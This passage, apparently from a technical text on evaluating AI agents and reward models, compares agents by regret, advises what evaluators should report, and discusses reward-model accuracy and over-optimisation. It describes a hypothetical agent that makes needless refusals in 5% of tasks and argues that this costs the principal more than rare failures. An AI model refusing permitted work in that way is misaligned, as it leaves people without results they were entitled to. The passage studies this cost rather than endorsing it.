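| B | A loss of 1 in 0.1% of tasks | 0.1% | 0.0010 |
| C | Needless refusals, costing 0.2 each, in 5% of tasks | 0% | 0.0100 |

Agent A misbehaves 30 times as often as Agent B, but the principal loses less than a third as much from Agent A. Agent C never does anything bad under the test, yet it has the highest regret, because regret also includes the good results that an agent fails to deliver.

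To turn a failure rate into a regret, the evaluator has to estimate how much the agent lost in each case compared with the best available action, including cases where it did too little. Even then, Agent B fails so rarely that the evaluator needs about 3,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Someone who most fears a disaster may care more about B's loss of 1 than about any average, and would want the worst losses reported separately.

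### What to report

A single score is hard to interpret without knowing the choices behind it. The table lists what an evaluator should state for each kind of measure.

| | Comparing utility functions | Comparing rankings of policies | Loss from the chosen policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normaliser | The central value and norm used to rescale each function | The canonical form and norm, and the constant that links distance to loss | The best and worst values that define the range |
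| Reference value | The score of an unrelated utility function | The score of an unrelated ranking | The value without the agent, or with the original model |
| Environments | The weight of each outcome or step | The transition probabilities, or the sample of behaviour | The available options and how often each task arises |
| Optimisation strength | How far a policy can move before the score stops being informative | The set of policies that any guarantee covers | The method, the amount of training or the value of N, and the stopping rule |

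Evaluators should compare a reward model's accuracy with the score for guessing, which is 50% with two responses and 25% with four. They should also say which language models wrote the responses, since accuracy on one model's responses may not carry over to another's.

A reference value makes an improvement easier to judge, as the results of Malik and colleagues show. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, raised the language model's average from 54.1 to 54.5. The best of the 17 reward models raised it to 60.7, so the model with the highest benchmark score achieved only about 6% of the largest improvement observed.

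The stopping rule matters because these are the best results from several points in training and several settings. A developer who can't test each version would probably do worse. A report that gives only the peak also leaves out how quickly quality falls after it. Results at several strengths of optimisation, including some beyond the peak, would show how much a developer risks by optimising too far.
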